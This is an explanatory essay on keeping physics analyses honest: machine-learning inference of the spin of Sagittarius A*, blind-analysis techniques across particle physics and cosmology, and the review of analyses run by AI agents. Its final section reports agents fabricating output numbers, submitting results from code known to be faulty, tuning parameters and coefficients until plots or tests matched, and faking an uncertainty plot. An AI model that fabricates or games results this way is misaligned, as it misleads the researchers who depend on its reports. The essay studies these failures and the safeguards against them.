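A recent dispute in astronomy concerns this problem. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio observatories worldwide to observe the gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers describe a black hole's spin with a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the theoretical maximum. They cannot see the spin directly, so they infer it by comparing the observations with simulations of hot, magnetised gas.

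In June 2025 Michael Janssen of Radboud University and colleagues published a series of papers called *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope*. They trained Bayesian neural networks on a large library of synthetic observations and applied them to the telescope's data from 2017. The networks estimated that the black hole has a spin of about 0.8 to 0.9 and an axis pointing roughly towards Earth.

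The team modelled how the telescopes and the processing distort the signal, compared network designs, checked the networks on synthetic data with known answers and repeated the inference while varying the known errors in the real data. These steps address noise, calibration and unstable training. But the synthetic data come from simulations of the gas, so they cannot show whether those simulations describe Sagittarius A*.

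Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that a supermassive compact object lies at the galaxy's centre, told the news site Live Science that he found the work interesting but that artificial intelligence was not a miracle cure. He worried that the limited quality of the data could have biased the result.

The simulations may be a bigger problem than the data. When the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration compared its simulations with observations of Sagittarius A* in 2022, every model failed at least one test, and most of the strongly magnetised ones varied more in brightness than the real source does. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues distinguish errors in a model's physics, numerical approximations, statistical assumptions and description of the instrument. The team's tests mainly cover the statistical assumptions and the description of the instrument, while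 the excess variability points to an error in the physics or the numerical approximations.

The spin estimate could still be right, because a simulation can get the flickering wrong and still predict correctly how spin affects the rest of the signal. But the quoted range of 0.8 to 0.9 is valid only if the library describes the gas well enough, and it would probably be wider if it included the uncertainty about that. The spin of such a massive black hole does not change noticeably over a few years, so the same networks should return the same value for later observations. Agreement would make a fault in the 2017 data less likely, but it would not rule out an error in the simulations, which would shift every estimate in much the same way.

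## Blinding an analysis that uses machine learning

Physicists have to decide when they have checked an analysis enough, and knowing the result can sway that decision. They tend to stop looking for mistakes sooner when the result is expected than when it is surprising. Blinding removes this influence by hiding the result until the analysis is final.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 100 and the true value is 103. The analysis contains two mistakes, one that raises the result by 4 and one that lowers it by 3, so the first answer is 104. The team searches for the cause of the disagreement, corrects the first mistake and gets 100. Because this matches the accepted value, the team stops searching and publishes with the second mistake still in place.

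Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and consider it probably the most common bias of its kind in their field. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. Klein and Roodman also compared published measurements of four particle properties, including the lifetime of the neutron, with the average before each measurement and with the modern value. The χ² was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern values, where about 83 would be normal, so the measurements were closer to what physicists already believed than to the modern values. This suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because experiments that share a technique can also share an unnoticed fault.

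Knowing the answer can also bias how a team selects events. In another of their examples, an analysis starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten requirements that each keep 90%, which should leave about 872. If the team sets each requirement at a point that happens to keep 1% more events than expected, 963 remain, an excess of about 3 sigma. Biasing every requirement by 1% takes some effort by hand, but a team that trains a network also chooses its inputs, size, threshold and stopping point, and any of these choices could be biased.

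In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that particle physics and cosmology are not especially susceptible to the bias that blinding guards against, but that scientists in those fields happened to notice it and decided to act.

### Hiding the signal region

Modern blind analysis in particle physics began around 1990 with E791, a Brookhaven experiment that looked for a forbidden decay of a kaon into a muon and an electron. The team drew a box around the mass and momentum expected from this decay, hid the events inside, and tuned its selection on the events outside. It then opened the box and found no events.

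CMS did something similar in its 2012 search for the Higgs boson. Its earlier data had shown a hint of a signal near 125 GeV, so the collaboration fixed and approved its selection before looking at the signal region in the new data.

While the region is closed, analysts can still study the sidebands, measure efficiencies and predict the background. They cannot examine the candidates inside the region, so they may miss a background that exists only there. If the signal region also requires a classifier score above 0.9, they can look at high-scoring events at other masses and low-scoring events at 125 GeV. They can use both sets to check whether the score behaves as expected, provided that the score and the mass are nearly independent in the background.

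### Shifting a clock

Hiding a region of the data is little use when nearly every event is signal and the aim is a precise measurement. In the early 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus that needed an angle of about 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and did not measure the true angle until he had finished everything else.

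The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab blinded its analysis. It stores muons in a magnetic ring and measures how fast their spins turn relative to their direction of travel, which gives the strength of their magnetism. An earlier experiment had found a value about 3.5 sigma from the theoretical prediction, so many physicists had a preferred answer. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the collaboration shifted the detectors' master clock from its nominal 40 MHz to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. That range is 50 parts per million wide, about 400 times the final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million.

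The shift rescales all the times by the same factor, so analysts could still see the oscillations, test their fits and measure how much each correction moved the result. Five teams worked in parallel, each with an extra secret offset in its software. After they had finished and independent reviewers had examined their work, the teams switched to a common offset and compared results. This could expose a mistake by one team without revealing whether the shared answer agreed with theory.

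An offset still lets analysts see which way a correction moves the result. KTeV, an earlier Fermilab experiment on kaons, therefore also multiplied its result by a secret +1 or −1. It had to remove the sign first, while keeping the offset, to finish evaluating its systematic uncertainties.

### Altering cosmological data

Cosmologists cannot set aside a signal region, because nearly every galaxy carries information about the parameters they want to measure. They could hide only the final numbers, but Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, consider this weak protection. Someone may forget to switch on the blinding code, or draw a theoretical curve over the data and see which parameters fit. They argue that a good scheme must be able to turn an expected result into an unexpected one and an unexpected result into an expected one, preserve the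 checks that reveal errors, and be practical to run.

Their method for DES alters the summary statistics, the numbers that condense a catalogue of galaxies, such as how closely the distorted shapes of galaxies match at a given separation. For each measured number dᵢ, the software calculates

altered dᵢ = dᵢ + dᵢ(Θ_ref + ΔΘ) − dᵢ(Θ_ref),

where dᵢ(Θ) is the theoretical prediction for parameters Θ, Θ_ref is a known reference and ΔΘ is a secret shift. Suppose theory predicts 10θ for one statistic and 5θ for another, with a reference of 0.80 and a secret shift of 0.05:

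| Statistic | Measured | True estimate of θ | Altered | Estimate the team sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10θ | 8.10 | 0.81 | 8.60 | 0.86 |
| 5θ, correctly measured | 4.05 | 0.81 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| 5θ, with a measurement error | 3.50 | 0.70 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

The correct pair still agrees and the faulty pair still disagrees by 0.11, so the team can find the error without learning θ. Real predictions are not simply proportional to the parameters, so the method preserves these differences only approximately. In a simulated DES analysis, it barely changed the quality of the fit. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* on cosmic shear (2021) used this method as the second of three layers of blinding. The first layer altered the catalogue and the third hid the final parameters. The collaboration had to pass a checklist of tests before removing each layer.

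DESI blinds the catalogue itself by shifting galaxies along the line of sight as if dark energy had a different history, which is kept secret. The galaxies' positions on the sky don't change, so analysts can still look for contamination by stars or for differences between parts of the survey. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (2024) first tested the scheme on simulated catalogues. The DESI team then added a second layer of blinding to the real, already blinded data. Because the team could remove this layer, it could check whether blinding distorted the analysis without revealing the true result.

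A blind that suits one analysis may fail for another. The Hyper Suprime-Cam survey in Hawaii had multiplied its measured lensing distortions by a secret factor. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Y3 results* (2025) used ratios of distortions, in which that factor cancels, so it would not have hidden the result. The team shifted the galaxies' estimated redshifts instead.

### Adding fake signals

A counting experiment can hide its result by adding signal-like events. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun released in a tank of heavy water. Cosmic-ray muons release neutrons too, so the software normally discarded everything within 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, it secretly let through events from part of that interval, which added an unknown number of real neutrons that looked almost identical to the signal. The collaboration also removed between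 20% and 40% of all events, because otherwise analysts would have known that the true count could not exceed the visible one. Analysts could still study the full properties of the events without knowing how many were signal.

The LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave collaborations used secret fake signals to test their people as well as their software. A small group had permission to move the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. In September 2010 a strong signal appeared, apparently from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, and physicists nicknamed it the Big Dog. The collaborations analysed it for months and drafted a discovery paper before they opened an envelope in March 2011 and learned that the signal was fake. The exercise showed that they could recognise and evaluate a signal like that one, but it could not test how they would respond to a waveform that theory had not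 predicted.

The LUX collaboration, which ran a dark-matter detector in South Dakota, mixed fake events called "salt" into its data for the same reason as the Sudbury team. Analysts who saw a few promising events could not tell whether they were real, so they had no reason to adjust the selection to keep or reject them.

Secretly adding fake signals to the data causes a problem when a network trains on that data. The network will learn to recognise the fakes, and removing them from the data at unblinding does not undo their effect on the network. The team then has to retrain it after the answer is visible, so the training procedure has to run without any human choices.

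### Schemes for neural inference

Simulation-based inference makes some of these methods harder to use. So does field-level inference, which works from a whole map of the sky instead of summary statistics, because theory does not predict the value of each pixel. One option is to analyse decoys. In *KiDS-Legacy* (2026), an analysis of gravitational lensing, an outsider held the key to the encrypted real measurements while the team analysed several versions of the data, all but one of them shifted.

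Nazli and Sellentin (2026) point out in *Jumbled* that an earlier set of decoy catalogues tripled the computing an analysis needed, and they propose altering the calculation instead of the data. Their scheme targets a sampler, a program that tries many parameter values and records how well each one fits. When the sampler tries Θ, the scheme secretly evaluates the fit at f(Θ) but still records Θ. For example, if the best value is 2 and f(x) = x − 2, the recorded results peak at 4. Applying f to the recorded values moves the peak back to 2 without repeating the analysis.

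The blinding function rotates and shifts the parameters by random amounts that the software chooses at run time. The blinder, the data-hosting team and the software-development team each hold only part of the information needed to undo this. Nazli and Sellentin recovered the original results in three simple tests, the most realistic of which estimated two cosmological parameters from simulated lensing maps.

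Nazli and Sellentin's suggested settings may hide too little. If the blinder allows one standard deviation either side of the expected values, the shift can be at most 0.7 standard deviations per parameter. The rotation is around the centre of that range, so it changes the direction of a discrepancy but not its size. For two equally well-measured parameters, a result three standard deviations from the expected one would still appear two to four away. An analyst could tell that the result would be surprising, which fails the first requirement of Muir and colleagues. A larger range would fix this. Nazli and Sellentin expect the scheme to work with neural approximations of the likelihood, but their tests used ordinary samplers.

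A network that returns the posterior directly needs a blind on its output. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2026), an analysis of lensing maps with neural networks, trained and validated the networks on simulations alone. Before unblinding, the team ran two checks on the real data:

- It checked that the networks' summary of the real maps lay among their summaries of simulated maps.
- It compared the posteriors from all the networks in its ensemble, after moving every one to the same fixed point. The team could see whether the networks agreed and whether the posteriors had a sensible shape, but not where they were centred.

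The published plot for the summary check colours each simulation by its true cosmological parameters. Anyone who saw this plot before unblinding could guess the result from the colours of the nearest simulations, so a blind check needs a version without the colours.

### Rules for learned components

A team can follow the schemes above and still bias its result through the networks. Four rules reduce that risk.

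1. **Freeze every choice before unblinding.** This includes the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers that people choose before training), the input variables and the working point, which is the threshold on the network's score. The expected sensitivity is often almost the same over a wide range of thresholds while the observed result fluctuates. Thresholds of 0.88 and 0.92 might promise the same sensitivity but give 2.4 and 3.1 sigma in the data, and a team that knows this can pick the one it prefers. For a network trained only on simulation or calibration data, the team should freeze the trained weights too, because retraining can also move the result.

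2. **Train on folds.** As ATLAS and CMS do, the team should score each event only with a network that did not train on it. Suppose a team instead predicts its background from simulated events used in training. The network has partly memorised them and lets through 50, although 60 of an equal number of new events would pass. The real data contain 60 background events, and the team reports an excess of 10, or 1.4 sigma. An event should keep its fold throughout the analysis. If one network's output is an input to another and the folds differ, the second network may receive scores from a copy of the first that trained on the same events.

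3. **Log every retraining.** If a team trains 20 versions of a network and reports the one with the largest excess, the chance of at least one two-sigma fluctuation is 37% if the versions are independent. Similar networks select many of the same events, so the true figure is probably lower, but nobody can estimate it without knowing how many versions there were. The log should include abandoned versions and the reason for each change.

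4. **Decide what a failed check will lead to.** Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by accident, will produce at least one failure 64% of the time even if nothing is wrong. Without a rule, the team may investigate failures only when it dislikes the result. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* on second- and third-order shear (2025) set its criteria from 50 simulated datasets with noise. The team unblinded only after the fit quality, the difference between its two kinds of measurement and the gain in precision all fell within the range of those simulations.

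Unblinding can also expose a problem, so the team needs to plan for that. The table includes two cases that Klein and Roodman discuss.

| Problem after unblinding | Response to agree on in advance |
|---|---|
| The selection left out a requirement that would have removed an obvious background | Keep the events and set a weaker limit, or add the requirement and estimate how much the late change affects the statistics |
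| There are too many events, but they do not resemble the signal | Treat the excess as possible background, without removing individual events |
| Someone finds a programming error | Correct it, change nothing else, rerun the analysis and publish both results |

Publications should state which steps came after unblinding. Under MacCoun's rule, analysts may continue after unblinding but must report the later work as less credible. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020) required three internal reviewers to agree explicitly before unblinding and committed the team to describing any later analysis in a separate section, though the team ended up needing none.

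*UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) did need such a disclosure. An external collaborator had prepared three versions of the galaxies' redshift distribution, two of them shifted, but near the end of the project the main authors accidentally learned which was real. After unblinding, the team found an error in the code that estimated a correction to the average redshift and had to rerun the inference. The team reported both events and said that knowing the answer had not influenced its choices. Readers have some reason to believe this because the team had written most of the paper beforehand.

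### Training on the hidden data

A weakly supervised search, such as CWoLa, has to train on the signal region, but the analysis can still be blind. Blinding restricts what people see, so a program can read the hidden events as long as nobody sees any output that depends on the answer. Training and scoring on separate folds of the data addresses the separate problem of a network memorising the events it later scores.

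The team can freeze the training procedure even though it cannot freeze the trained network. It fixes the mass windows, the inputs, the number of networks to average and an automatic stopping rule, then runs everything once. CMS first tested its anomaly searches on simulated events and a control region. It trained its autoencoder outside the signal region, on 1.9 million jets from collisions where the two jets pointed in widely different directions. CMS resampled these jets to resemble those in the search.

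The scores reported while a classifier trains can reveal the result before unblinding. If the classifier separates events in the signal region from sideband events better than chance, there may be a signal, and an analyst who sees the score may keep adjusting the network until the score rises. The software should therefore hide these scores for real data in the signal region. The team can more safely measure the efficiency by adding simulated signals, since it only has to count how many of the simulated events pass.

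Another approach is to unblind a small random sample of the data. An early LIGO search tuned its analysis on 10% of its data, then left that part out of the result. Klein and Roodman recommend discarding the unblinded sample if it is larger than about 30% of the data, because choices tuned to it would otherwise affect the final answer. The sample must also cover all running conditions, so the first month of data would be a poor choice. The small sample is a serious drawback for a CWoLa search. If the full data contained 500 signal events, a 10% sample would contain about 50, probably too few for the classifier to learn from.

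### Using control data twice

Control data can bias an analysis even when the signal region is blinded. Analysts often use control data to choose a background model, then include the same data in the final fit. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues connect this to post-selection inference, drawing conclusions from data that also helped select the model. The stated uncertainties usually don't account for the selection, so they can be too small.

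Suppose two background models predict 10,000 and 10,200 events in the control region, and 1,000 and 1,060 in the signal region. The team chooses the model whose prediction is closer to the control count. If the first model is correct, chance will push that count above 10,100 about 16% of the time, and the team will choose the wrong model. Its signal-region prediction will then be 60 events too high, nearly twice the standard deviation of 32 expected from chance. No one has looked at the signal region, and the fit shows good agreement in the control region because the team chose the model that way.

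The team could choose the model with one random half of the control data and fit the other half. The fit would then be a fair test of the chosen model, but the choice would be based on fewer events and be wrong 24% of the time. When plausible models differ this much, keeping both in the fit and including the difference in the uncertainty is safer. The team can check the coverage with artificial datasets, as long as it repeats the choice of model for each one.

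A learned correction makes this problem worse, because a flexible network can copy the control region's chance fluctuations. If the same events then enter the fit, the model will match them too closely, and the fit may constrain the nuisance parameters more tightly than the data justify. Training the network on some folds of the data and applying it to the others helps here too.

### Errors that blinding leaves in place

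Klein and Roodman write that blind analyses "solve one and only one problem". LHCb kept R_K hidden until its J/ψ check had passed, but misidentified hadrons still distorted the published result. In the Muon g−2 experiment, an error in the detectors' shared timing that no monitor caught would have affected all five teams equally, so their agreement would not have exposed it.

Blinding can also delay an obvious discovery. Klein and Roodman describe a physicist's search for a rare decay of the pion into an electron and a neutrino. An earlier experiment had put the rate below about one in a million, so the team concentrated on suppressing background. Then the team heard that another group had seen the decay at about one in 10,000. The physicist looked in a different part of the data and found a signal that had been visible since the first day. Letting analysts fully explore a small open sample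 would avoid this kind of delay.

An absurd result can be a sign of a mistake, but a blinded team does not see the result until the end. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result the team knows is wrong just because the analysis was blind. The team should correct the mistake and disclose that it did so after seeing the result.

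## Reviewing results and analyses written by AI agents

Blinding does not find mistakes, so large collaborations also put each result through several rounds of review. Reviewers work mostly from documents and plots, so they find it hard to judge a machine-learning component. Since early 2026, physicists have shown that AI agents (language models that plan, write and run code with little human input) can carry out most of an analysis, which someone then has to check.

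### How CMS approves a result

Under the review procedure CMS described in a 2011 article, a physicist proposes an analysis to the conveners, who lead a working group on a subject such as the Higgs boson. The group hears progress reports until the conveners schedule a pre-approval talk, and every member of the collaboration can read the documentation at least a week beforehand. An Analysis Review Committee, usually three people from elsewhere in CMS, then takes over the questioning. Once the analysis team has answered the committee's questions, the collaboration freezes the documentation and announces an approval talk two weeks ahead. Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on the draft before it goes to a journal.

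A team may not see its result until late in this process. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* follows a group that had to satisfy its conveners and review committee before it could unblind its data, and saw its signal a few hours later. Fermilab explains that some of its physics groups worked the same way, so the reviewers approved the procedure rather than the result.

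Each group of reviewers can examine different parts of a learned component:

| Reviewers | What they can examine | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Code, network inputs, training plots | An error in a tagger or simulation that the whole group uses |
| Review committee | Full documentation, calibrations, any extra test it requests | A fault in a type of event that nobody thought to test |
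| Collaboration readers | Draft paper and internal documentation | Most things the documentation leaves out |
| Journal referees | The paper | Nearly any fault inside the network |
| The other experiment | The published result, compared with its own data | An error that both experiments share |

With LHCb's 2021 R_K result, reviewers who saw only the J/ψ check and the plots had little reason to ask for more tests.

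### Why ATLAS and CMS work separately

ATLAS and CMS can check each other because they work independently, with different detectors and different reconstruction software. A miscalibrated calorimeter in one experiment is therefore unlikely to produce the same false signal in the other.

Suppose two experiments each have a 5% chance of publishing a particular false signal. If their errors are independent, both will publish it 0.25% of the time. If one percentage point of each 5% instead comes from a simulation program that both use, both will publish it about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often, even though each experiment's error rate is still 5%.

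ATLAS and CMS already share statistical software as well as simulation programs. According to *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (Feickert and Galli, 2026), about 92% of CMS analyses use a program called Combine, which ATLAS has added to its own software collection. Most analyses in the field build and fit their likelihoods with the same two packages, RooFit and Minuit2. Sharing software helps because thousands of users find bugs sooner than a few would. A team can also repeat a fit in pyhf, which does not depend on RooFit. That would expose a fault in the fitting software but not in a shared simulation.

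A shared pretrained network would increase this overlap. On 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral, a French AI company, announced a statement of intent for a long-term partnership to develop a single "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated LHC collisions. Physicists would use it to reconstruct collisions, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and evaluate future detector designs. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the aim was shared AI that could serve the whole physics community. CERN and Mistral did not give a release date, name the experiments that would use the model, or explain how physicists would validate it.

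If ATLAS and CMS both adapted such a model, a mistake in the simulated collisions could shift both experiments' results in the same direction. Each experiment could correct many errors by measuring its taggers' pass rates in its own data. Anomaly searches would be harder to protect, because a model that had learned to reconstruct some unusual jets as ordinary ones would probably not flag them. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich consider it infeasible to prove that such a model will keep its performance under every change in the data, so physicists have to verify it after training, separately for each use. An experiment could also keep an algorithm that was not derived from the model and compare the two on the same events.

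### An analysis run by agents

The most ambitious test of agents so far comes from Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who released *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* in March 2026 and revised it in June. They built a framework called Just Furnish Context on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A physicist writes a short prompt, such as a request to measure the properties of the Z boson with data from ALEPH, an experiment at the LEP collider that preceded the LHC. The agents then plan the analysis, select events, estimate backgrounds and uncertainties, fit the data and write a full report.

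Other agents review each stage, imitating how a collaboration works. A "physics reviewer" receives only the prompt and the work itself, so the framework's checklist cannot guide its judgement. A "critical reviewer" applies the checklist. A third program looks for warning signs such as negative event counts, and an "arbiter" decides whether the work passes but may not overrule those warnings.

A human controls only the unblinding. The agents first work with artificial data, then analyse a random 10% of the signal region. The software then stops, and a physicist can approve the full analysis, request changes or end it.

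Moreno and colleagues present six analyses, five with ALEPH data and one with CMS data. They also used an older model to run four analyses on data from DELPHI, another LEP experiment, but do not report the numerical results. Each analysis took about ten hours, including waits for usage limits, on a subscription that cost about $200 a month.

Nine of the measured values have published counterparts, and eight agree with them to within two sigma. The exception is the width of the Z boson, which came out 3.4 sigma below ALEPH's own value. The efficiency of the agents' event selection changed with the collision energy, and the agents had not fully corrected for this. The width depends mainly on how the collision rate away from the Z peak compares with the rate at the peak, so the remaining error carried over directly into the measured width.

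Agreement with a published result can also mean very little if the uncertainty is large. The agents measured the rate at which Higgs bosons decay to tau leptons as 1.20 ± 1.13 times the Standard Model prediction, while CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. The two match closely, but the agents' result is also only about one sigma from zero. Their value for the strength of the strong force was 9.8% off, but still appeared to agree because its uncertainty was about 17%.

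### What the agent reviewers caught and missed

One of the ALEPH analyses measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how jets split into smaller jets that nobody had published for electron–positron collisions. In the first draft, the agents claimed that the data excluded the standard simulation programs at high significance. An agent reviewer traced this false claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the agents withdrew it before any person saw it.

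The Higgs analysis went less well. The first full fit gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents had assigned an arbitrary 35% uncertainty to the main background, pairs of top quarks. They had already measured that background in a control region but had not used the measurement in the fit. When they did, the result became 1.20 ± 1.13. Under the framework's rules, the reviewers had passed the analysis and a human had approved it before the first full fit.

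The correction was sensible, because a measured background is better than a guessed one. But the agents made it after seeing a low result, and it moved the answer close to the expected value. Klein and Roodman warn of stopping bias in this situation. The agents might not have looked as hard for a mistake if the first answer had been 1.0.

The agents had also written a faulty goodness-of-fit test, which gave nearly every fit a p-value of about 0.99. With a standard test, the main Higgs fit had a p-value of 0.065, a narrow pass. A reviewer who saw only the p-value from the faulty test could have accepted a model that did not describe the data.

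Moreno and colleagues found that the agents often identified a problem correctly but listed it as a limitation instead of fixing it. Some figures were nonsensical because current agents are poor at inspecting plots. They also point out that collaborations keep their internal reviews private, so language models have probably never learned which mistakes experienced reviewers look for first.

The agents that wrote and reviewed these analyses all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, much as networks trained on one simulation share its errors. When the group repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models, one of them, Claude Fable 5, produced a negative signal strength. The results were compatible within their large uncertainties, and each model ran only once. Still, a team should log every agent run, as it should every retraining of a network.

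### When the agent has read the answer

The framework hides the signal region from the agents but can't hide the published result. The agents that analysed ALEPH data could search a library of LEP papers, and a language model's training data may also have included the published value. Hiding only the data gives little protection against adjusting an analysis until it matches a known number.

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) supervised Claude and OpenAI's Codex through a measurement of thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis. They did not try to blind the agents, which received ALEPH's earlier thrust paper at the start and wrote all the code. Physicists approved each major choice, compared the event counts with ALEPH's and inspected the plots, where they found an unexpected excess in one direction and traced it to a region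 of the detector. A published result can help a team find programming errors in such a project, but once the team has used it that way, agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that the measurement is right.

A similar project in November measured how often collisions produce J/ψ particles. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the work into five stages and had a physicist review each one. In proton collisions, the ratio of the new values to the published ones averaged 1.000 over 39 ranges of momentum and angle, but the individual ratios varied by 21.5%, so some new values differed considerably from the published ones. In collisions of lead nuclei, the average ratio was 1.158 over only six ranges.

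In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent reproduce a simulated study of Higgs boson decays at a proposed collider, and told it not to look up the published numbers. The study calculates a Bell observable, a number that tests whether two particles are more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. The agent's values came within about 2% of the four published ones, and the team did not adjust the analysis after comparing them. But nothing prevented the agent from looking up the published numbers, and Gao and colleagues call the test "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded".

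They then asked the agent what in the detector simulation distorts the Bell observable, a question with no published answer. The agent traced the largest effect to the requirement that muons be isolated from other particles, which rejects more decays at some angles than at others. This is better evidence of useful reasoning than the reproduction, although a person still had to judge the physics and approve every change to the main analysis.

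Testing an analysis on data with a different right answer is a stronger form of blinding. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one public dataset and up to 7.5 hours to write an analysis program. It then freezes the program and runs it on 10 to 40 "sealed worlds", simulated CMS datasets with different hidden values. A program that always reports the known Higgs boson mass of 125 GeV fails in a world where the mass is 115 GeV.

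For each world, the basic penalty is

ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1),

where σ is the agent's stated uncertainty, σ_ref is that of an expert analysis, and z is the agent's error divided by σ. The score is e^(−2 × average penalty), with further deductions for a shared bias or a poor method. Suppose an agent's errors are as large as the expert's but it states half the uncertainty. The average of z² is then 4, the penalty is about 0.8, and the agent scores only about 20% of what the expert does.

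The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 60% of the expert score over four tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 31%. A score of 60% is roughly what the expert analysis would get with 60% of the data. Gemini beat the expert in some sessions on one task. The hidden worlds use 13 versions of the detector's response, so the test doesn't measure how an agent would handle a detector fault outside that set.

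### Collider-Bench

Reproducing a published search also tests judgement, because papers leave out details. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten such tasks, drawn from four CMS searches. The agent reads the paper, simulates a hypothetical particle with public software and predicts how many events the search would select in each bin. It cannot see the published counts during the run. Each agent attempts every task three times, with 2.5 hours per attempt.

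For comparison, a physicist did the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as an assistant. An agent passed a task if its error was no larger than the physicist's worst, which was equivalent to getting every bin 33% wrong. Even the strongest agents passed only some of the tasks, and on average none reliably beat the physicist working with Claude.

The agents were better at predicting the shape of a distribution than its total size. The total is

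N = σ × L × B × ε,

where σ is now the cross section, L is the amount of data, B is the fraction of particles that decay in the required way, and ε is the selection efficiency. With a cross section of 10 femtobarns, 35.9 inverse femtobarns of data, a decay fraction of 30% and an efficiency of 10%, the search should select about 11 events. An agent that leaves out the decay fraction will predict 36. If the data rule out anything above 20 events, it will exclude a particle that the data allow. The plot will have the right shape, so nobody will see the mistake by looking at it.

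These results date from May, and agents have improved since. In October, *TheoPhysEval* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, at under $3 each. Those problems have definite answers, but a data analysis requires many choices that can't be checked against an answer key. The November results from HEP-Ex-Bench suggest that agents still need expert supervision for complete analyses.

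### Fabricated and adjusted results

An agent's result may be false even when the code looks complete. In *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, agents repeatedly wrote a plausible simulation, ran into an error or found that the program was too slow, and then filled the output file with fixed numbers or a simple approximation. Such a file has the correct format, so a reader can't easily tell that its numbers didn't come from the simulation.

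Faroughy and colleagues used a language model to check 364 runs of Collider-Bench for fabricated results. It classified 6% as fabricated, mostly from smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The strongest models almost never fabricated results, but they could still submit bad ones. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 found that the simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and corrected the code. The corrected version did not finish in time, so the agent submitted the numbers from the faulty one.

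Adjusted results are harder to detect than invented ones. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation that took two weeks instead of the usual year. In *Vibe physics* (2026), his account of the project, Schwartz reports that Claude had changed parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later, when Claude could find no more mistakes, a good-looking plot with uncertainty bands turned out to be largely faked. Schwartz concluded that only an expert in the subject could judge the work.

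In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) recorded a similar problem while supervising Claude through 57 sessions of writing cosmology software. The agent fixed ten problems by itself, using tests that compared its output with an established program, but the tests missed three others. Adjusting a coefficient until a test passes can hide an error from that test, and the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. It changed the design only after Nguyen supplied the missing concept.

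Journal review does not reliably catch such mistakes either. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes a paper in *Physics Letters B* that used an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim examined it after publication and concluded that it was wrong. He warned of papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct".

### Proposed safeguards

Physicists can reduce these errors by letting agents write less of the code. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, propose that physicists turn established calculations into tested tools with fixed version numbers, which agents can call but not rewrite. Each tool would carry a machine-readable "contract" that lists its units, conventions and range of validity. Software could then refuse to combine tools with conflicting conventions, such as different ways of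 normalising event weights. This might prevent some of the wrong totals in Collider-Bench. It would not stop an agent from choosing the wrong tool, and an error in a popular tool would spread to every analysis that used it, but physicists could use the version numbers to identify the affected results.

Audit trails help reviewers tell an honest mistake from an invented number. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every number in a paper trace back to runnable code and that agents be unable to change the measure of success. It also recommends that a second agent, preferably using a different language model, check the work without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Gao and colleagues fixed their random seeds and kept complete logs and checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed.

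Moreno and colleagues suggest that collaborations should require an independent reimplementation of key results. They rebuilt the statistical model of their Higgs analysis in Combine and got the same answer at every point. This tests the fitting code well, but a rebuild of their first fit would have given 0.34 again, because it would have copied the arbitrary 35% uncertainty. A reimplementation protects against more errors if the second team starts from the data and makes its own choices, but that takes much more work.

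Moreno and colleagues ask collaborations to set standards for disclosing and documenting the use of agents and for assigning responsibility for errors. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), the report of a panel of journal editors, offers a starting point. The editors agreed that an AI system cannot be an author, that people remain accountable for their papers, and that authors should disclose substantial help from AI, though they disagreed about how detailed the disclosure should be. They also agreed that reviewers must not give confidential submissions to unauthorised systems. A collaboration would need a similar rule for unpublished data, since an agent may send what it reads to an outside company's servers.

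### More analyses to check

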